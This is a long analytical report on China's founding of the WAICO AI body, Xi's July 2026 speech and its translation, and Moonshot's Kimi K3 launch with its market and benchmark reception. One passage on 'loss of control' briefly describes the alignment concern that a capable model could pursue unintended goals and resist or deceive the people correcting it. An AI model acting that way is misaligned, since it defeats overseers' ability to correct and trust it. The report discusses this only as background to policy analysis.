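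The full list of founders is harder to establish. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names only five foreign signatories: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly former Soviet states, adds Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Oman also signed. These reports identify eight of the 12 Asian founders but do not show whether India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore joined. Vietnam and Iran were not founders, since they were among eight countries that signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

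The founders include Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, which each have more than 200 million people. But WAICO began without the United States, where the companies behind the most capable models are based, so its members cannot regulate what those companies do there. They could only set conditions for selling in their own markets.

Oman's reasons for joining WAICO show that a government may feel it gives up little by doing so. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that Ali Amer Al Shidhani, the undersecretary who signed for Oman, expected membership to bring shared knowledge and access to the latest AI technology and research. He pointed out that Oman had presented its views on AI at forums in both the East and the West, and it had attended the UN's AI dialogue the week before. A country that already works with both sides can join WAICO without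 choosing China over the United States.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that WAICO was a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She thought Xi was betting that WAICO would appeal to developing countries that could not afford the best American models and disliked following rules they had not helped to write. She considered the offer more attractive than most, but said China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations had not been particularly successful. She would want to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed WAICO was gaining ground.

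### What WAICO is for, and whether it can bind its members

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" based in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though this does not make it part of the UN, and aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The remark is friendly but gives WAICO no UN mandate. In the same speech, Guterres argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a principle that applies equally to China and the United States.

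The RCC lists more concrete tasks: harmonizing technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Forum Macao, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, adds joint research and narrowing gaps in access to AI.

Of these, standards could matter most. A technical standard for AI might specify how to test a model for a certain danger, or how a program acting for a user should identify itself to a website. Such a standard can have an effect without being law. If enough governments include it in their purchasing rules, companies that want their business will follow it. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has long published standards that are voluntary until a country writes them into law.

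WAICO can give its members orders only if they granted it that power in its treaty, as UN members did with the Security Council. In their summaries of the agreement, neither the Chinese ministry nor the RCC mentions a council, a voting rule, a budget, inspections or penalties. WAICO must have some organs to function, but nothing in these summaries suggests that it could make a member ban a model, admit inspectors or adopt a standard, so cooperation through it appears to be voluntary.

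The agreement may not have bound the 29 countries immediately, because governments usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and many treaties take effect only once a set number have done so. China wanted WAICO fully operational as soon as possible, according to the headline of *Cina* (2026), from the Chinese state radio broadcaster CRI, so it was not yet fully operational on 17 July.

### Xi's four observations

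In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. He mentioned the United States only as the place where the workshop was held. He then asked how people should get along with thinking machines, how to keep decisions safe when algorithms help make them, how governance can keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit while the gap between countries widens. He answered with four "observations".

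Xi did not name any American policy, so readers have to infer which ones he meant from his wording and recent events. The inference is easy for the second observation and much harder for the third.

The first was about openness. Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to use AI throughout their industries. Most governments could agree to this without giving anything up. His request contrasts with American chip controls and with American companies that sell their best models only as closed services, but the contrast is less sharp because Trump's 2025 AI plan also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. TNW reports that at the UN dialogue a week earlier, Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, and American officials argued that heavy regulation would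 stifle breakthroughs.

Schaefer found the passage notable for what it meant inside China. People had speculated that Chinese companies would soon have to stop releasing their models' weights, because training had become so expensive that they needed revenue from closed models, and because stronger models are more dangerous to release. She took Xi to mean that China was not ready to stop. She thought the popularity of Chinese models abroad gave China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. That goal fits oddly with a speech about sharing, though open weights limit how dependent a country can become.

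The first part of Xi's second observation, on security, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". At face value, this was a request for more regulation than the Trump administration wanted. Schaefer read it mainly as a signal to Chinese regulators, and expected them to test models more before release and tighten the rules on what companies may publish.

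Xi then asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials have used this language for years to criticize American export controls, especially those on chips. His audience could also think of a recent example, the June order that had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

This is Xi's most demanding request of other governments, because agreeing would mean siding against Washington. It is also vague, since Xi offered no way to tell an overstretched security claim from a sound one, and every government that restricts a technology believes its own reasons are sound. Other governments could also cite the principle against China if it restricts foreign access to its own open models. Rebecca Arcesati, who heads technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin,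 told DigiChina that, according to media reports, China might do so.

In his third observation, on culture, Xi asked that AI not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations", and that "humanity's common values" shape its values. His target was probably the dominance of American models rather than a particular American policy. Developers train these models largely on English text, and people in many countries now consult them about politics, history and religion. In practice, Xi was supporting each government's right to decide what AI systems in its country should say.

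Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, expected policymakers in Washington to dismiss such lines, but did not think they were the intended audience. Most countries have no leading AI lab and have reason to fear exclusion. She doubted that China would apply the principle when it was inconvenient. Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and the traditional Chinese characters it still uses. Xi praised this kind of cultural independence, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

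In his fourth observation, on institutions, Xi called for "true multilateralism". He wanted countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, agree soon on a global framework, and help the Global South so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". The corresponding American policy is to refuse to let international bodies regulate AI.

The official English text refers to a "consensus-based" framework, which in UN usage suggests that no country objects. The Chinese phrase, 具有广泛共识的, is closer to "enjoying broad consensus". A framework could have broad support without the United States, so the Chinese version describes something China might achieve. It also matches Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for rules that most countries could accept.

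The other is the role of the UN. In its 2025 action plan, China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. In 2026 Xi asked only that countries recognize the UN's "important role". One speech is little evidence of a change in policy, and Guterres attended as a guest. But the weaker phrase leaves more room for a Shanghai-based organization outside the UN.

Xi turned to WAICO after discussing China's own AI industry. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that the organization was China's answer to "the call of the Global South". He did not explain what it would do first, how countries would share its costs or how they would make decisions.

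The presidents and prime ministers who spoke after Xi were supportive. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Tokayev, Guterres and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand all echoed Xi's proposals. This is the host's paraphrase of four speeches, so it is weak evidence of what each speaker was willing to endorse.

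### The pledges

Xi made three promises to developing countries for the next five years. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would develop centres for cooperation on using AI with six groups of countries: BRICS (named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, ASEAN in South-East Asia, and CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system.

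The training pledge is small when divided among developing countries. The Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, has 134 members. If China divided the places evenly among them, each would get about 37 over five years, or seven or eight a year. That could make a difference to a small country's AI ministry, which may employ only a few specialists, but little to a country as large as Indonesia or Nigeria.

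The weather system is the easiest promise to check, since anyone can count the countries that use it. It is also useful whatever China's motives, because a good storm warning saves lives and many poor countries have weak forecasting services. The centres are the vaguest promise. Xi gave no budget, locations or opening dates, and the six groups overlap. Egypt, for instance, belongs to the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS. In the official English, China will develop the centres "with" these groups, which sounds more like a partnership than building them "for" (面向) the groups, as in the Chinese text.

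Unlike the observations, the pledges come with no public demands on other states, and they do not respond to any single American policy. They fit a broader contrast in which China offers help and the United States imposes restrictions. But Xi did not promise chips or computing power, which Li Qiang had called a bottleneck the year before. A ministry that wanted to run K3 on its own machines would still have to obtain the chips. China is short of advanced chips because of American controls, which may explain the omission.

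### "Loss of control" in Chinese and in English

Near the end of the speech, Xi used the word 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control". Arcesati told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. In January, he had raised it about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, so he may have mentioned the risk for AI in one of them.

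Xi used the word in the closing passage, in a sentence about the speed of progress, rather than under the second observation, on security, where one would expect it. The translators kept it in the official English version as "forestall loss of control", but they changed the rest of the sentence and several other phrases about risk.

| Chinese text | More literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
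| 坚持发展和安全并重 | give equal weight to development and security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 内生和衍生风险 | risks that arise within AI and risks that follow from it | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| 推动构建……体系 | promote the building of systems (of laws, monitoring and so on) | "put in place" |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | the more precisely we must judge how far regulation should go | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" |
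| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The first row shows the largest change. In Chinese, Xi described a balance between growth and security, a standard formula of his government. The English keeps only the security side, so China sounds more cautious to foreigners than to its own officials.

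The last two rows come from a single Chinese sentence built on the pattern "the faster AI advances, the more we must...", with which Xi tied the need for safeguards to the pace of the technology. The English loses most of that link, and its "constantly refine" suggests routine maintenance, so the Chinese sounds more urgent here. The Chinese also warns against regulating too much, since judging "how far regulation should go" means avoiding excess as well as neglect. The changes therefore do not all shift the meaning in the same direction, and they look more like the habits of official translators than an attempt to present a different policy abroad.

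The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) adds another ambiguity because it covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In the official English version, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms help to make decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, uses "safety". Either translation is correct, so an American safety researcher and a Chinese police official could both approve of the sentence but want quite different things.

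The same problem affects "control". Arcesati points out that "controllable" (可控) has long been a common term in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She thinks Xi's "loss of control" probably does mean AI systems going wrong, but she doubts that this amounts to concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. These researchers worry that a capable model could pursue goals its developers never intended, and resist or deceive the people trying to correct it. A leader who fears loss of control could instead be worried, for example, that criminals might misuse a model or that a faulty one might run a power grid badly.

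Arcesati sees one hint that Xi may have meant more. "Inherent" risks, as opposed to "secondary" ones, could include flaws in the model's design. As evidence against that reading, she cites an essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theoretical journal, which described human control much more broadly and included preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. Her doubt seems justified, because Xi used the term "inherent" only once, without defining it or attaching any measure to it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also left the sentence containing it out of its English summary of the speech, although it kept the line about human control.

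Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, was somewhat more hopeful. She told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had tended in earlier speeches to leave safety until last or mention it briefly among other topics. This time Xi gave AI's risks a prominent place, and a few days earlier he had discussed AI safety in some depth at a national science conference. Lu's explanation is that Chinese officials saw the dangers as remote while their country's models lagged behind, and that a country that wants to lead must address what worries everyone else. She did not claim that policy had changed. China still regulated mainly the uses of AI and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, which is consistent with how little Moonshot published about K3's safety at launch.

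### The planners' and the internet regulator's documents

Two Chinese agencies issued documents to accompany the speech. One of them, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, published an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. Costigan highlights its line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". Xi made the same offer in his speech. The commission also steers much of China's industrial policy, so helping other countries and finding users for Chinese technology are likely to go together.

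China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip or repairing software. Agents were also the theme of the conference. At its smaller sessions, Sacks heard speakers ask whether the law should treat an agent as a person who can be liable for damage, and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number from manufacture to disposal. They also asked whether agents from different countries could work together, and under which technical standards.

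According to Costigan, the regulator devoted a section of its initiative to "respecting diverse governance models", which means that each country may regulate agents in its own way. That will appeal to governments that do not want instructions from Washington or Brussels, but it is harder to reconcile with WAICO's task of harmonizing standards. For example, an agent may be unable to book a flight from Jakarta to São Paulo if Indonesia and Brazil set incompatible rules for identifying agents or handling their users' data.

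## The first week: was this another DeepSeek moment?

Kimi K3 arrived during a bad week for technology shares, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall it caused. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the launch to 16 July, while Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) dates it to 17 July. Moonshot probably announced K3 around midnight in Beijing, which was noon on Thursday in New York.

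### Share prices from 16 to 23 July

That Thursday the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 7/16/2026* (2026). Chip companies in the S&P 500 lost 4.3%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). The selling spread to Asia on Friday, when markets fell 6.5% in Taipei, 4% in Tokyo and 3% in Shanghai, according to Choe's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). The Nasdaq lost another 1.4% that day, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 17* (2026).

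Investors had other reasons to sell. Chip shares had been under pressure for weeks, Choe writes, because people thought they had risen too far and doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on hardware. The war with Iran had pushed oil from about $76 a barrel to nearly $87 in a week. Netflix fell 9.4% after disappointing forecasts. South Korea's stock market, which two chip companies dominate, fell 6.4% on one day that week and 8.9% on another, then was closed on Friday for a holiday. Investors there had almost certainly sold before they could have heard of K3.

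*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) agrees that the selloff had already begun but argues that K3 made it worse. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite reporting a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a Japanese company that investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%.

The quick recovery suggests that K3 was not the main cause of the fall, since the model had not become any less capable in the meantime. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, rose 0.6% on Monday 20 July, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026). On Tuesday it rose 5.2%, according to Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026).

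Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4% on the day K3 launched. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, lists the drop among the signs that investors might be repeating the panic of 2025. But Reuters noted that Bloomberg News had reported the same day that Google was months behind schedule with its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 23 July, Alphabet fell 7.1% and the Nasdaq fell 2.15%, more than the index fell on the Friday after K3's launch, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). Alphabet had just raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to roughly $200 billion.

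K3 may have made investors less patient with such sums. Ji and Pedone interviewed Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data for *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. He expected capable open models to put pressure on the American labs' prices, but said the anxiety about spending predated K3.

K3 had a much clearer effect on the shares of other Chinese labs. Bloomberg reports that Zhipu fell 28% on Friday, its worst day since listing, and MiniMax fell 16%. On Monday, while American chip shares were recovering, Zhipu fell another 19.6% and MiniMax 11.8%, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). Zhipu had lost about 42% of its value in two trading days, a month after its GLM-5.2 had sent its shares soaring. Goldman Sachs thought investors doubted that any Chinese lab could hold the lead at home for long.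 Nvidia, which lost 17% in one day over R1, was down only 1.2% on Friday afternoon.

### "China just erased America's AI lead"

Axios changed its account of K3 from day to day. On Thursday, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that people had been using the model for only hours and warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability. Friday's headline was *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Saturday, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the lead as "all but erased".

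Friday's Axios article relied mainly on rankings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. K3 came first in front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see. In the general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Axios contrasted these results with CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems.

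That comparison mixes two kinds of measurement. CAISI had used a range of tests, while Arena ranks models by which answers voters prefer. A lab can lead a preference ranking and still be months behind on harder work. Axios was also more careful in its article than in its headline, writing that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago" and that it expected GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 to reopen some of the gap.

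David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, cited K3's front-end ranking on Friday when he called the model's performance "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was already arguing for light regulation as the way to beat China. An Associated Press (AP) story carried by Newsday (2026) reported that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thought K3 might be the biggest release of the year. He had an obvious interest in people taking Arena's rankings seriously.

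Other outlets exaggerated too. Fortune ran O'Brien's AP story under a headline that called K3 "just as good and half the price". O'Brien had written only that K3 appeared to be catching up, and "half" came from Bank of America's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Gordon wrote that Moonshot claimed K3 substantially outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, although Moonshot had said in its launch post that K3 was behind that model overall. Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put the gap at "a matter of weeks".

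### How reporters connected the model to the speech

Reuters reporters Chen, Hall and Baptista presented K3 as a sign that Chinese open-weight models were gaining quickly on closed American ones. Analysts told them that the timing of Xi's speech, a day after WAICO's founding, linked China's technical progress to a formal diplomatic platform. George Chen of The Asia Group made the strongest claim, that China intended to lead the world in both AI technology and standards. K3 is only modest evidence that China could achieve this.

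In a story republished by Advisor Perspectives, Bloomberg's reporters wrote that Xi had used the rise of China's models to claim a role in shaping global rules. They mentioned that Moonshot had announced K3 hours before he spoke, but their main evidence was how widely Chinese models were used. These models handled 63% of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also predates K3, so the reporters' argument did not depend on when Moonshot launched the model.

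Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) also paired the launch with the speech. The analysts it cited thought K3 had narrowed the American lead and shown the limits of chip controls. *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, did not mention the speech. It put China a few months behind and quoted the technology specialist Alvin Graylin, who thought K3 turned frontier models into a commodity. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Chinese models' high test scores might not reflect real learning.

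Chinese state media claimed less for K3's abilities than Axios did. In the Global Times, Zhang's *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026) called the model further evidence of China's rising capabilities but told readers that "objective gaps still remain". China Daily's editorial of 20 July, *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), cited the Arena victory and specified that it was on one coding benchmark. The editors still concluded that the United States had lost its monopoly on cutting-edge AI. They mainly contrasted American companies that decide who gets access with a "more inclusive" Chinese approach, and they hoped that WAICO's members and those of the Global Partnership on AI would not become two camps. Their argument requires only that K3 be good enough and available to everyone.

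Moonshot's stand at the conference was fairly bare. Samm Sacks, a technology policy specialist (no connection to the White House adviser), told DigiChina that visitors could win free tokens by following the company on the social network RedNote. A young woman working at the stand excitedly pitched K3 to her as "the next DeepSeek moment".

### Did Moonshot time the launch for Xi?

DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the speech and the founding of WAICO. The AP thought the timing was probably no coincidence. Neither cited a document, an official or anyone at Moonshot, so both inferred coordination from the dates.

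Judging by the dates, Moonshot probably wanted to launch during WAIC. It had K3 on display at its stand there, and by Thursday Axios had already reported that Xi was expected to speak. The Beijing government advertised the model on its website on 18 July, but cities usually promote a local company's success once it has happened.

Moonshot launched K3 without releasing the weights and then ran out of computing capacity, but neither is strong evidence that it rushed to meet a political deadline. It left a similar gap between launch and weights with K3.1 Pro in the autumn, when there was no speech by Xi to explain it. Mowshowitz points out that servers are often overloaded after a popular release.

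Moonshot had good commercial reasons to choose that week. WAIC drew more than 1,100 companies, and its organizers counted over 260 large models debuting there, according to Zhang. With so many other launches at the conference, K3's date is probably weak evidence that Moonshot timed the release to Xi's speech. Axios reported that DeepSeek was expected to release an updated model soon, so Moonshot had a reason to go first. K3 would also look weaker once newer American models came out. Moonshot was reportedly considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong too, which made investors' attention especially useful.

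Another possible motive for not waiting was fear of new restrictions. Reuters had reported earlier in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models.

Moonshot probably timed the release to coincide with the conference, and may well have chosen the eve of the speech for publicity. There is no public evidence that officials arranged the timing.

### K3 beside R1

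Mowshowitz argues that R1 caused a panic in January 2025 because several things happened at once, most of which had little to do with how good the model was. Some of them also applied to K3.

The reaction to DeepSeek was driven partly by a widely misread $6 million cost figure. Mowshowitz likens the mistake to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. No such number drove the reaction to K3. The AP reported that Moonshot had not even said which chips it used. Graylin told DW that Chinese labs were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost, but the article gives no source for that estimate.

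DeepSeek had also put R1 in a free, well-designed app that showed the model's reasoning as it worked, which was new to most people. Anyone could try it that day. K3 had a free version too, but the economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it too busy whenever he tried. Within three days Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Nobody could download K3 that week either, although much of the press already described it as open. Many people therefore knew K3 only from rankings and other people's demonstrations.

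Unlike R1, which was startlingly cheap, K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet. The Standard puts its average price across input and output at $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $1.40 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for GLM-5.2. An expert on Chinese AI quoted by Semafor saw the price as a risky attempt to escape the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Some commentators still described them that way. Graylin told DW that for most customers a small difference in knowledge was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more, but Fable 5's output costs only 3.3 times as much as K3's.

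R1's timing was also lucky. It came out just before a series of American releases, when DeepSeek compared most favorably with its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks it was very clear within two weeks that the American labs were still ahead. K3 had to compete from its first day with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old.

The hardest point to judge is how much of a surprise K3 was. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" a week before the launch. Gordon reports that Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. These were well-informed people, and K3 came sooner than they expected. Musk, however, had been asked when China would rival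 Fable 5. By Moonshot's own account K3 did not quite do that, so his forecast could still have turned out right.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, considered K3 very good but "roughly where I would expect on the curve", and therefore unlike R1. Mowshowitz offers some support for this view. A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Someone who had extended that line in June would have predicted K3 fairly well, unlike someone who had read only about chip shortages.

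### A moment every two months

Between R1 and K3, Mowshowitz counts ten occasions when people could have declared another DeepSeek moment, or roughly one every two months. Nine were Chinese releases, including Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and K2.5, several DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 and the AI agent Manus. The tenth was OpenAI's GPT-5, which frightened people by making American progress look slow.

He describes a recurring sequence in which a Chinese lab releases a model, somebody cites an impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America's lead is gone. He says the gap seems to close so often because China appears to fall a day further behind every day that its labs release nothing, then catches up all at once.

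Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model of six months earlier. The gap is six months on release day, grows to twelve by the eve of the next release, and then drops back to six. Newspapers write about the gap when it falls, so twice a year they tell readers that China is catching up, even though the average gap stays at nine months.

Mowshowitz isn't neutral. He thinks releasing the weights of very capable models is dangerous, and he objects to politicians using Chinese progress as an argument against regulation. The pattern he describes also can't show that China is making no progress. He thought the gap was at its smallest since R1, and the headlines would be the same whether or not it had really narrowed. But he does show that a single launch is poor evidence of whether China is catching up.

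Some analysts still thought the label was fair. The Standard cited analysts who called K3 a watershed that had established Chinese models as a global competitive threat. Hou thought the second shock could be larger than the first because "we've built a whole lot more" since 2025, so more money was at risk if cheaper models drove prices down. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sunil Tirumalai of UBS asked what would happen if Chinese models became much better and much cheaper.

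Investors could also take reassurance from what followed the first shock. In South Korea, Financial News' *DeepSeek shock?* (2026) noted that chip shares had surged in the year after R1, and reported disagreement over whether K3 was bad for Samsung and SK Hynix at all. K3 needs dozens of chips to run well, so its release is a weak reason to sell shares in chipmakers.

The "DeepSeek moment" label fits the reaction in Washington better. Mollick had predicted that people would treat K3 as a DeepSeek moment whether or not it was one, and policymakers soon did. DW reported that by 23 July Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

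## How close Kimi K3 was to the best American models

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, titled his report on Kimi K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese systems were six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot AI itself said that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better overall. Even a model that matched those two would have trailed Anthropic's Mythos models, which only selected institutions could use. Most published comparisons leave out such restricted models, so they measure only the gap with publicly available models.

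### Scores on the main rankings

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, all run at maximum effort. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A different selection of benchmarks could easily have reversed K3's narrow lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35, 24 test vision or work as an agent, only three test reasoning or knowledge, and none covers long texts, hacking or advanced mathematics.

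Outside testers also ranked K3 near the top. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6, Moonshot's previous flagship. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than intelligence. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar office work from thousands of files. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives Arena's scores for front-end coding.

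| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Arena, front-end coding | Voters' preferences | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| AA-Briefcase, overall rating | Quality of office work | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 |
| AA-Briefcase, pass rate | Share of marking criteria met | 51% | 56% | 42% |
| AA-Briefcase, turns | Average steps per task | 83 | 67 | 50 |

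The four-digit ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points on Arena, which by the usual formula means voters would prefer K3's work about 57 times in 100 and Fable 5's about 43. That is a clear lead, and K3 was the first Chinese model to top that ranking. On GDPval-AA, another test of office work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, which means it would win about 63 times in 100.

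K3 did much worse in mathematics. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported by The Decoder. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. According to scaling01's reading of Epoch's preliminary results, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old, on FrontierMath.

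A lab can narrow the gap faster on popular benchmarks than on other tests by training for the tasks those benchmarks reward. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) considered K3's scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks and made it somewhat worse at other work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, so he had an interest in that conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint from Ethan Mollick, who has no rival model to sell, that people were judging K3 on "fairly saturated" benchmarks instead of very hard problems. A benchmark is saturated when all the best models score near the maximum, so its scores no longer show which is better.

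K3's good scores did correspond to useful work, though. A month after the launch, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By contrast, they wrote, nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

### Wrong answers, tokens and time

Artificial Analysis reported that when K3 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. This "hallucination rate" was up from 39% for K2.6.

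K3 got 46 out of 100 questions right and gave a wrong answer to 51% of the other 54, or about 28. Its predecessor, K2.6, got 33 right and gave a wrong answer to 39% of the other 67, or about 26. So K3 gave many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. But when K3 couldn't answer correctly, it was more likely than K2.6 to make something up.

Token use is a stronger point against K3, at least on long jobs. On AA-Briefcase, K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, nearly three times as many as K2.6, although it needed 21% fewer than K2.6 to complete the whole Intelligence Index. The average AA-Briefcase task took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as with Fable 5, and cost $10.57, more than with Opus 4.8. Some of the delay came from Moonshot's slow servers, and other hosts could run K3 faster once they had the weights. But K3 also took 83 steps per task, which is harder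 to attribute to the servers.

Most models do better when they reason for longer, so a model that needs twice as many tokens as another to reach the same score is less capable. The main rankings list how many tokens a model used separately from its score, or not at all. Both scaling01 and Mowshowitz therefore think K3's scores make it look closer to the American models than it was.

### From a score to a number of months

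Analysts usually express the gap as how long ago the best American model was as good as the Chinese model is now. This requires a common scale for comparing models evaluated on different tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one. It gives each model a capability, $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $s$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

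A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match all the known results as closely as possible, so a good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's ECI more than a good result on an easy one. Epoch doesn't have to choose by hand how much each benchmark counts.

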